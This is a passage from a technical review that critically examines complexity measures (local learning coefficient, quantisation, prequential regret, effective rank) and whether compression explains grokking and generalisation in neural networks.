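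On XOR, the measure rose again after generalisation and then fell, with turning points at 15 (5 × 3) and 20 (5 × 4). Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two solutions, one that treats all four combinations of two digits separately and one that handles (0, 1) and (1, 0) together, leaving three cases. They did not look inside the network to check, so their only evidence is that the turning points match these multiples of three and four.

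In the connectivity tables for modular addition, connectivity was high at the start of training, lower after memorisation at step 200 and higher again after generalisation at step 7,600. An untrained network of this kind is close to linear, so it counts as simple, as it does under coarse-graining.

Weight decay may explain part of the later fall in the LMN. The networks used SiLU neurons, which output z/(1 + e^(−z)) and are nearly linear when the weighted input z is small. By step 7,600, the decay would shrink a weight that receives no gradient to about 23% of its size at step 200. Smaller weights make SiLU neurons closer to linear and lower the LMN, whether or not the network has found a rule. The paper has no random-label control to separate the effect of weight decay from the effect of finding a rule.

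The reported LMN also describes only part of the function. Liu and colleagues drew their lines between activations of the first hidden layer and followed them to the logits. When they started from the embeddings, which covers nearly the whole network, or from the second hidden layer, the LMN levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later change. Two networks with the same outputs but different first layers can therefore have different LMNs, and a researcher needs to know which layer to use.

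The number of evaluations also grows with the square of the number of inputs. The 961 pairs of addition modulo 31 form 461,280 lines, which require 9.7 million evaluations. A set of 50,000 images would require about 26 billion, so a researcher would have to work with a sample.

### The volume of good weights

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of the trained weights by at most ε. As ε shrinks,

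V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Each time ε halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify weights that are good enough.

| Excess loss near the solution | Weights with excess loss below ε | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc with area πε | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | strip with width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 10-fold |
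| w₁⁴, with w₂ unused | strip with width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |

In an ordinary ("regular") statistical model with d parameters, every parameter matters and λ is d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to the weights do not change the function, so λ can be much smaller. In the two-weight network that multiplies its input by 6, λ is 1/2 at (2, 3), (1, 6) and (60, 0.1), because only the product of the weights matters. The curvature of the loss, however, is almost 300 times larger at (60, 0.1) than at (2, 3).

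The LLC enters the free energy of a solution, a score that combines fit and complexity:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss per example. Bayesian learning, which maintains a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with the data, favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 100. With 1,000 examples, F is 169 for A and 741 for B. With 100,000 examples, F is about 10,100 for A and about 6,200 for B. The preference switches from A to B at about 17,600 examples, where B's lower loss begins to outweigh its extra complexity.

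If a memorising solution and a rule both fit the training data perfectly, the first term is zero for both and the one with the lower λ is favoured. This makes precise the idea that the rule should be favoured because it is simpler. But the theory describes Bayesian learning. For networks trained by gradient descent, the evidence for similar transitions is empirical, and the formula does not give how many steps a transition takes.

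### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network. Researchers instead let the weights wander randomly around their trained values w*, while a pull towards low loss and another towards w* keep them close. The probability of visiting weights w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where nβ sets the strength of the first pull and γ that of the second. The estimate is

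λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

Without the second pull, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the estimate, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. The steepness of the rise doesn't matter because the walk travels less far along a steep direction than along a shallow one, so the average rise in loss is the same.

The second pull spoils this exact balance. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. With the same settings and an excess loss of (w₁w₂ − 6)², the two-weight network gives these approximate values:

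| Weights | Sum of squares | True λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 13 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 1, 6 | 37 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 60, 0.1 | 3,600 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The estimate of the coefficient depends on how the network stores the function, even though the true coefficient does not. Weight decay can therefore change the estimate without changing the function.

Urdshals and colleagues list further problems. The usual proofs that such a walk samples correctly do not hold for all neural networks, and the estimate changes with β although in theory it should not. For models with millions to billions of weights, their estimates are only in the hundreds, which they consider unrealistic. They therefore compare estimates only between checkpoints of one model, with all settings fixed.

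### Quantising Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues first connect the LLC to description length. They prove that a sender can describe n independent examples with about λ log n more bits than a sender who already knew the true distribution. The proof assigns short codes to models that occupy a large volume of weights, because their weights can be specified less precisely. With a million examples, a regular model with 1,000 parameters needs about 10,000 extra bits, and a singular one with λ = 50 needs about 1,000. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, and shows only that such a code exists.

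They then tested whether networks with a higher LLC are harder to compress in practice. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to a grid and found the smallest number of grid intervals that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A higher number means the model is harder to compress.

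The required number of intervals increased with the estimated LLC. Straight lines fitted only to selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98 for every model shown. Other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

The fit supports the theory less than its R² suggests. The theory predicts that the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, rises in proportion to the LLC, but the straight lines fit the number of intervals itself. The sizes don't match either, since the leading term of the formula is only 0.00000007 bits per weight for an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5. The experiment can therefore test only whether the LLC and the number of intervals rise together.

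The local learning coefficient (LLC) and the required number of intervals might be correlated only because both increase with training. The LLC rose smoothly with the number of training steps in all but the smallest models, and Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the required number of intervals against the training step. Comparing models with the same amount of training but different LLCs would be a stronger test.

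The relation also weakened with other forms of compression:

| Compression or disturbance | Relation with the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the grid's range chosen to minimise loss | close to linear over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | increasing, but less linear |
| Cutting the rank of weight matrices | mostly increasing, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
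| Noise proportional to each weight | mostly as expected: a higher LLC, less tolerance |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | no simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | loss curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the result for equal-sized noise reflects changes in the size of the weights during training.

As Pythia trains, its LLC rises, but Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that its block complexity falls. The weights become more orderly, but they must be specified more precisely to preserve the network's performance. Whether Pythia "compresses" therefore depends on whether one measures patterns in the weights or the precision that the function requires.

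None of these experiments compares a memorising network with one that has learned a rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking.

### The surrogate for the 48-layer transformer

Zhang, Shen and colleagues could not calculate λ for their 48-layer transformer, so they built a much simpler model, the Singular Feature Machine, in which complexity is easy to count. It has one weight for each pair of Fourier frequencies, where one frequency applies to the input x and the other to the input y, giving p² weights, or 9,409 for p = 97. Addition needs only the p pairs with equal frequencies, because their waves combine into a wave in x + y.

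The researchers use half the number of non-zero weights as an estimate of λ. This estimate is p²/2 = 4,704.5 when all weights are active and p/2 = 48.5 when only the rule's weights remain. It equals λ for a regular model with a fixed set of active weights, but the true λ of a singular model can be much lower.

The machine alternates between two steps. It first adjusts each weight according to how well the corresponding wave matches the remaining errors, then sets every weight smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold comes from a penalty of β ln n for each non-zero weight, where β sets the penalty's strength. Complexity therefore drops sharply by design, because the second step removes weights and the complexity measure counts those that remain. Gradient descent on a transformer has no such step. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp transition is a property of the objective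 they designed and that they have not proved anything similar for transformers.

Their estimate of Kolmogorov complexity for this machine is the same count of non-zero weights multiplied by a constant number of bits. It has to fall whenever the stand-in for λ falls, so it adds no independent evidence.

The explanation for the delay has a more serious problem. The researchers treat n as an effective sample size that grows during training, and argue that a growing n raises the threshold and eventually favours the rule. Their formulas imply the opposite. The threshold is √(2β ln n / n), which for β = 1 falls from 0.30 at n = 100 to 0.04 at n = 10,000. They give the memorising solution a free energy of βp² ln n and the rule nε + βp ln n, where ε is the rule's remaining error. With β = 1, ε = 1 and p = 97:

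| n | Memorising | Rule | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65,000 | 1,700 | rule |
| 1,000,000 | 130,000 | 1,001,300 | memorising |

The rule can keep its advantage over the memorised table at large n only if its error shrinks towards zero during training. The switch to the rule would then depend on how fast the network learns it, which the free-energy formula does not describe. The surrogate illustrates how much smaller a rule can be than a memorised table, but it does not explain why grokking happens late.

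### The prequential code

The prequential code measures complexity without describing any weights. A sender and a receiver share the inputs, the untrained network, the random seed and the training procedure. The sender transmits the first answer using the untrained network's predictions, and both sides train on it. They repeat this with the updated network until the receiver has all the answers and the same trained network as the sender. Each answer takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability the network gave that answer *before* training on it.

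Suppose the network gives four successive correct answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. Encoding these answers takes 1, 0.51, 0.15 and 0.07 bits, or 1.74 in total. If the final network gives each of the four a probability of 0.95, encoding them all with it would take 0.30 bits. The difference of 1.44 bits is the regret, the extra bits needed because the network was still learning.

For addition modulo 113 with 2,554 training pairs, a learner that only memorises has to guess each new answer, so its code takes 17,400 bits. The final network gets all the answers right, so the regret is also 17,400 bits. If another learner guesses the first 500 answers and then learns the rule, its regret is about 3,400 bits.

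Both sides start from the same seed, so the measure excludes arbitrary details of storage, such as the 3,875 bits needed to specify the order of 512 neurons. But regret depends on the order of the examples and on the training procedure, so it reflects how the network learns as well as the function it ends up with.

In 2018 Blier and Ollivier found that prequential coding gave deep networks much shorter description lengths than codes that transmit the weights. The 2025 Cambridge thesis *Methods for Constructing and Exploiting Information Measures for Neural Networks* describes prequential coding as still the standard method. It proposes an alternative that uses intermediate data sets with some false labels, but this alternative is competitive only in certain cases.

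### Regret and the information in the weights

No part of a prequential message describes the weights, yet the receiver ends up with them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove how the two are related. Let X be the training inputs, Y the answers and θ the trained weights. Under one condition,

expected regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y)

where H is entropy. The right-hand side is the number of bits that the weights contain about the training answers. Randomness that comes from the training procedure cancels out.

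The condition requires that the probability the trained network gives to all its training answers together is at least as high as the probability, given the weights, that those answers were the ones in the training data. It fails if the network fits its data badly. It can also fail under strong memorisation, when the training answers can be inferred almost exactly from the weights.

A network that memorises 2,554 answers with 99% confidence in each gives the whole set a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². If its weights identify the set uniquely, the second probability is 1 and the condition fails. But the proof implies that the resulting error in the bound is no larger than the final network's code length for the set, here 37 bits. This is small compared with a regret of 17,400 bits, so the theorem remains nearly correct for a network that memorises with high confidence.

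Yang, Shi and colleagues also derive a guarantee on test error from the regret, but it is vacuous. Their proof requires a description of which examples were in the training set. With 10 training and 10 test examples, there are 184,756 ways to split them. If a network gets ten of the twenty wrong, a random split puts all ten errors in the test half with a probability of 1 in 184,756. The guarantee excludes only outcomes less likely than this, even when the regret is zero, so it always allows every test answer to be wrong. The same calculation holds for any number of examples. This does not affect the theorem about information in the weights, but the paper does not prove that low regret leads to generalisation.

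### Does regret track the generalisation gap?

To test the connection, Yang, Shi and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. They divided the training images into up to 40 blocks of increasing size and scored each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. The table gives linear correlations with the generalisation gap for networks with training accuracy above 85%.

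| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best earlier measure, combining information in weights and activations | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Estimated information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The values for the earlier measures came from a previous study with the same design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, regret also correlated strongly with the gap across 99 networks. Three of these networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. All three were small, with too much weight decay and a training accuracy below 25%.

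Regret tracked the generalisation gap, but a high correlation is almost guaranteed because the code scores each block before the network trains on it. Regret per example is in effect the average loss on unseen images minus the final training loss, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the same training loss. With the block sizes used for CIFAR-100, about half of the images are scored by networks trained on more than half of the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues are right that regret needs no separate test set, but computing it uses the training set as a series of test sets. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that simplicity itself explains generalisation.

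Regret is also hard to use for tracking a single network, since it summarises a series of training runs on growing amounts of data. In a grokking experiment, it would depend heavily on how long each run lasts. If every run stopped before the network generalised, a network that would eventually learn the rule would have the same regret as one that only memorises.

### Simple solutions that training does not find

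Each way of describing weights captures some patterns and misses others. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are description lengths for transformers that can capture every pattern a program can express. Under these measures, as the number of layers and the context length grow, the shortest total description of any data set becomes as short as the best one based on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant.

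The proof turns a transformer into an interpreter. Its fixed weights simulate a Turing machine, and learnable vectors placed before the input hold the program. A 500-bit program then takes about 500 bits to describe, plus a constant, however large the transformer is. The constant does not depend on the data, but for a small task it could be larger than the rest of the description. Shaw and colleagues also note that simulating a Turing machine is an inefficient way to use a transformer.

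If the program is instead stored in the feed-forward weights, the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length. The matrices are highly structured, but their rank grows with the program, so reducing the rank does not compress them well. This is a practical example of spectral and algorithmic measures disagreeing, as they do for the identity matrix.

Shaw and colleagues then built a version that gradient descent can minimise. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The weights have a shorter description if they cluster around a few shared values. They tested this version on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The final column gives accuracy on inputs unlike those in training, such as longer sequences.

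| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Total description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution needs about 3,200 times fewer bits for its weights than the trained one, and it fits the training data better. The objective therefore ranks the two correctly, but gradient descent from random weights did not come close to the simpler solution. Shaw and colleagues saw the same failure in a two-layer perceptron that only had to copy its input. The perceptron's shared values merged into a single cluster, so its weights took many bits to describe. The researchers suspect that something similar happens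 in the transformer.

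## When compression happens and whether it causes generalisation

If compression causes generalisation, a network should compress no later than it generalises, and forcing it to compress earlier should make it generalise sooner. Three studies from 2026 tested these predictions on modular arithmetic. They measured compression as a fall in the number of directions that a network's weights or activations use. Much of that fall comes after the network generalises, and forcing a network to have low rank has so far not helped it generalise.

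### Rank keeps falling after grokking

In a July 2026 audit, Truong trained small perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps and tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that holds one vector for each number. To make the networks generalise at different speeds, Truong fixed the overall size of each network's weights at 1 to 1.4 times the size that an unconstrained network has when it groks.

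In networks that generalised quickly, the rank fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7 at the end of training. In the slowest, it fell from about 10 to 4. The rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. Measuring only at grokking could also hide a real difference between networks. At the smallest weight size, test accuracy on addition levelled off near 99% and the rank fell only from 46 to 42. With weights 5% larger, the rank fell from 48 to 12.

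In one-layer transformers the overstatement was smaller, about 1.3 to 1.5 times. Even a late measurement can be misleading, because some perceptrons with weak weight decay generalised at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while, then dropped to about 4 as their weights doubled in size.

Truong reports a lag between generalisation and compression of 17,000 steps for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks took to generalise. The lag runs from the step when test accuracy reaches 90% to the step when the rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall, so it can't be negative, and it measures when compression finishes rather than when it starts.

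Suppose the distance to the final rank shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 8,000 steps. After grokking, the network then takes 8,000 × ln 10 ≈ 18,400 steps to complete 90% of the remaining fall, however much it had already compressed. Truong's results for addition roughly match this model. The lag was 11,500 steps for 80% of the remaining fall and 24,750 for 95%, compared with 12,900 and 24,000 from the formula. Most of the compression can therefore come before generalisation even when the lag is long.

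### The effect of LayerNorm

The lag is less informative than the share of the total fall that a network has completed when it groks. Truong compared this share across designs in a smaller experiment with ordinary weight decay. One design used LayerNorm, which most transformers use to rescale the vector at each position to a standard mean and spread.

| Network | Share of the fall completed at grokking | Rank at grokking, relative to the final value |
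|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Perceptron | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | 3.2 |

Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays compression because it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To test this, Truong set the criteria in advance and trained a transformer that rescaled only the embedding vectors. Its share was 0.90, so insensitivity to scale does not explain the delay.

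Another possible explanation is that LayerNorm changes how early the network groks. The share is measured from the random initial weights, so it includes any fall in rank caused by weight decay removing the initial noise. A network that groks early has lost less of that noise by then, so its share will be lower even if it learns the rule in the same way. The experiment also used few seeds, and Truong treats the direction of the effect as better established than its size.

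Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who reported that rank and test loss fall together. But Yunis and colleagues used Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which has no LayerNorm. In Truong's own transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the embedding's fall was complete at grokking, so the two accounts differ less for that design than they appear to.

### A sharp fall at the transition

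*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (October 2026) separates the effects of memorisation, weight decay and generalisation more clearly. The researchers trained 30 one-layer transformers without LayerNorm on addition modulo 97. All 30 memorised the training pairs within 250 steps, and 29 later reached 95% test accuracy, between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

The effective rank of the feed-forward block's input weights fell twice. It first dropped to about 60% of its starting value over the first 4,000 steps, whether or not the network was close to generalising. The rank fell because weight decay shrank the random initial weights to 2% of their size over those steps, while training maintained the directions that the network was using.

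The second fall began when test accuracy averaged 34%, about 1,900 steps before the network reached 95%. Most of the fall (63%) came after the network reached 95%, and it was steepest about 900 steps after that. Across seeds, the timing of the fall had a correlation of 0.99 with the timing of generalisation, although every network had memorised the training data at nearly the same step. So the second fall is part of the transition to generalisation, not a delayed effect of fitting the training data.

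This need not conflict with a lag of 17,000 steps or more, because the two studies time different events. Truong records when the rank settles, while the October researchers record when it falls fastest. They also looked at different sets of matrices, and only Truong squares the singular values before computing the entropy. Both studies measured the embedding, where 22% of the total fall in rank came after grokking in the October transformers and 13% in Truong's transformer without LayerNorm. The 22% may be too low, because the October runs ended at step 25,000, which left the slowest network only 4,000 steps to finish compressing.

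The perceptrons differ more. In Truong's perceptrons with ordinary weight decay, about two thirds of the fall came before grokking, while in the October perceptrons, 99% came afterwards. Truong's had a decay strength of 0.5 to 4, but the October perceptrons had only 0.01. At 0.01, the initial weights had shrunk by only 12% when the network generalised, so hardly any noise had faded.

Their late fall also has a different cause. The strongest directions kept growing long after test accuracy had reached 100%, at a rate that depended on an optimiser setting. When the researchers changed that setting at step 20,000 to make the late updates about a hundred times smaller, the effective rank ended at 117.8 instead of 104.8, and test accuracy was 100% in both cases. These perceptrons can therefore generalise equally well with or without compression.

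### Measures that change earlier or later

Singular values measure how strong each direction in a matrix is, but not whether the outputs depend on it. The October researchers therefore also counted how many of a matrix's strongest directions they had to keep to avoid changing the outputs by more than 10%. For the feed-forward input weights, this count fell from 28 to 16 during the 3,000 steps before the model reached 95% test accuracy, and then to 14. Half of the fall had happened by about 900 steps before the model reached that accuracy.

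Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy, rather than outputs, can suggest compression where there is none. In the October perceptrons, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122. The gap between the correct answer and the best wrong answer had grown more than fourfold, so the outputs could change more before the network's answer changed.

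Truong cites two further measures. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, measured synchronisation among the network's Fourier components, which reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for loops in the cloud of embedding vectors, such as the ring that modular addition produces. The loops became prominent about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose.

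| Measure | Event | Steps relative to generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss, transformer | half of its fall complete | 2,000 before |
| Fourier synchronisation | final level reached | 1,700 before |
| Excluded loss, transformer | half of its rise complete | 1,000 before |
| Directions needed to preserve the outputs, transformer | half of the fall complete | 900 before |
| Effective rank of feed-forward input weights, transformer | steepest fall | 900 after |
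| Loops in the embedding | sharp rise | 1,000 after |
| Effective rank of the first layer, October perceptron | start of the fall | 6,400 after |
| Effective rank of the embedding, Truong's perceptron | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 17,000 to 18,000 after |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies define generalisation differently and time different parts of each change. In the October transformers, though, the rule clearly forms first. The network then stops relying on memorised components and uses fewer directions, and the effective rank falls fastest once test accuracy is already high.

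A measure that changes before a network generalises doesn't necessarily predict generalisation. In the October study, the concentration of the weights on single frequencies rose before grokking in nearly every network, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five perceptrons trained on random labels. Without those controls, the rise would have looked like a reliable early sign of grokking.

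### Networks that memorise without generalising

The October transformers had the same weight decay but generalised at very different times, so they can be compared directly at a single step. At step 12,500, 20 of the 30 had generalised. The table gives the average number of directions needed to hold 99% of each matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values).

| Transformers at step 12,500 | Embedding | Feed-forward input weights | Feed-forward output weights |
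|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that generalised later | 44 | 72 | 62 |
| 20 that had generalised | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| 1 that never did | 50 | 86 | 70 |

Weight decay can't explain these differences because it had acted on all 30 networks for the same number of steps. The differences are the best evidence in the three studies that low rank accompanies the learning of a rule. They are smallest in the embedding, the matrix that Truong's audit mainly relies on.

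The researchers also report that the effective rank of the feed-forward input weights fell by 60% after step 4,000 in the transformers that grokked, but only by 15–23% in the seven that did not. This comparison is weaker because six of the seven had less weight decay. The seventh had the same weight decay as the transformers that grokked, and its effective rank fell by 15%.

The random-label control used perceptrons. Those trained on shuffled answers lost 1.1% of their effective rank, while those that grokked lost 10.5%. However, the random-label networks classified only 84% of their training pairs correctly at the end, so they had not fully memorised them. The late fall in rank in the perceptrons that grokked depends on the very small gradients of a network with almost nothing left to learn. A network that still gets 16% of its training pairs wrong probably never reaches that state, so its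 rank may have barely fallen because training was unfinished. A transformer that completely memorised shuffled answers would be a better control, but the study has none.

### Imposing low rank from the start

Timing alone can't establish cause, so the October researchers also limited the rank directly. They replaced a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so that the rank of W could not exceed r. Training two matrices instead of one changes learning even without a rank limit, so they compared each limited network with a control that also used two matrices but had an r large enough to allow full rank. Each row of the table covers five seeds, and the averages include only runs that grokked.

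| Maximum rank | Feed-forward input weights: grokked | Average step | Embedding: grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished networks needed only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits still allowed the networks to represent the rule. If low rank caused generalisation, the limits should have helped, but they had no clear benefit, and the tighter ones often prevented grokking within the 25,000 steps.

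The causal view could still be right, because a limit imposed at the start may make it harder to find the rule as well as to memorise. Compression might still help a network that has already memorised its training pairs and begun to learn the rule, which could be tested by imposing the limit at that stage. The experiment is also small. In the control for the feed-forward weights, the onset varied by about 4,000 steps (one standard deviation), enough to hide a modest speed-up. For the embedding, a limit of 24 worked much better than a limit of 32, which suggests that chance or the difficulty of training had a large effect on the results.

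The control matters even more for perceptrons. Splitting the first layer into two full-rank matrices, as the control does, brought grokking forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667. Limiting the rank to 32 more than doubled the delay relative to this control, with grokking at step 4,133. That is still about three times faster than the ordinary network, so without the control, the speed-up could be mistaken for an effect of low rank.

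The researchers also penalised the sum of the first layer's singular values. This reduced the perceptron's effective rank from 116 to 79 before it generalised, but delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. The perceptron's solution uses most of its directions, so penalising them could be expected to hinder generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues' networks generalised with a penalty on spectral entropy, but they also generalised with weight decay alone.

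The opposite test is to prevent compression and see whether the network still generalises. The October perceptrons trained with a decay strength of 0.1 come close to this test. Their effective rank fell by only 0.5% after grokking, yet all five generalised, at step 13,400 on average. A fall in effective rank is therefore not necessary for generalisation in this design. Nobody has run an equivalent test on the transformers, where the rank falls much further.

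### Mixing activations during training

In April 2026, Truong and colleagues tried to prevent compression in the activations. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 and tracked the normalised spectral entropy of the last hidden layer's activations. The entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 before grokking and by only another 0.04 afterwards. A rapid fall, which they define as more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, began about 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

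To try to keep the entropy high, they replaced the activations z of each training example with the mixture 0.9z + 0.1z′, where z′ came from another example in the same batch. In a further version of this intervention, they also rescaled the weights at every step to match their size in ordinary training.

| Condition | Grokked | Average step | Delay | Size of the effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
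| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | – | – |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | about 5,000 | 0.70 (p = 0.044) |
| Mixing and rescaling | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | about 8,300 | 1.55 (p = 0.00005) |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy, and not the size of the weights, drives generalisation. But mixing doesn't directly raise the entropy. If z and z′ come from randomly paired examples with covariance matrix Σ, the mixture has covariance

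0.9²Σ + 0.1²Σ = 0.82Σ

All the variances shrink by the same factor, so the normalised entropy stays the same. The direct effect is on the network's answer, because a tenth of each logit now comes from an unrelated problem. This makes the training task harder, which could slow the learning of the rule and so delay the fall in entropy.

Another problem with the version with rescaling is that it changes two things at once, mixing and rescaling. The experiment doesn't include a group with rescaling alone, which would show how much of the delay comes from rescaling. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may alter the gradients and the optimiser's behaviour, and they call their evidence "interventional" instead of causal. The experiment establishes that disturbing the activations delays grokking, but it doesn't isolate entropy as the cause.

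In their perceptron that never grokked, trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers generalised, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They attribute the failure to generalise to the design of perceptrons. However, perceptrons in both later studies generalised on modular addition, so the cause is more likely to be a detail of this network or its training.

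### Forecasting when a network will grok

Truong and colleagues also used the entropy H̃ to predict how much training remained before a network would grok:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 4,700 remaining steps at an entropy of 0.70 and about 1,300 at 0.65. It explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time, and an individual forecast has a 95% margin of about ±6,000 steps.

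The reported average error is much smaller, at 4.1%, or 3.2% for networks left out of the fit. These figures come from the last measurement before grokking, at most 200 steps ahead. Predicting at that point that the network would grok immediately would have given an error of no more than 1.4% in an average run. The claimed advance warning of 12,370 steps is also hard to use. It starts when the error first drops below 20%, and nobody can tell when that happens without already knowing when the network will grok.

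Entropy predicted the remaining time much better than the size of the weights, which explained only 7% of the variance. But the comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative predictor, the number of training steps so far. Entropy falls steadily during training, so it may predict the remaining time well partly because it tracks how many steps have passed.

The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking. Individual networks grokked at values between 0.584 and 0.654, so some generalised before crossing it. So did three of the five new runs in a repeat. These results contradict the claim that every network crosses the threshold first. Entropy still takes little compute to measure and can warn that grokking is near in transformers of this kind, but the threshold doesn't mark the exact point at which a network generalises.

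### Checks for a claim of compression

These studies suggest five checks to make before linking a fall in a measure to generalisation. The table shows which checks the main experiments covered.

| Check | Truong, July | *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, October | Truong and colleagues, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | no | perceptrons only, incompletely memorised | no |
| Effect of weight decay alone | no | yes, in transformers | no |
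| Training until the measure settles | yes | not in all transformers | no |
| Several seeds | 3 to 6 in the main experiments | 30 transformers, 15 perceptrons | 10 to 30 |
| A change of weights that preserves the function | no | no | no |

The random-label network has to fit all its shuffled answers before the comparison is fair.

Researchers can separate out the effect of weight decay by comparing networks with the same decay at the same step, as in the comparison at step 12,500. With the usual form of decay in these experiments, they can also calculate exactly what remains of the initial weights. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, this is 0.999^t times the initial matrix after t steps. Subtracting it from the current weights leaves only what training has added. If the effective rank of that part also falls at grokking, fading initial noise can't explain the fall.

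Training should continue until the measure levels off, and the researcher should keep recording test accuracy because anti-grokking can set in much later. Each setting needs repeated runs, since grokking times differed more than threefold among the October transformers under identical settings. Experiments also need to cover enough settings. Truong found a correlation of 0.95 between weight size and when compression finished on addition using five weight sizes, but the correlation fell to 0.29 with nine, and Truong withdrew the earlier interpretation.

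The last check is easy for a ReLU network. The researcher multiplies each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a random positive factor, divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, and computes the measure again. This rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, so any change in the measure comes from how the network stores that function. If the change is as large as the fall during training, the fall is not evidence that the function became simpler. One remedy is to remove each neuron's arbitrary scale before measuring each checkpoint, by rescaling the neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. The researcher can then see whether the measure still falls.
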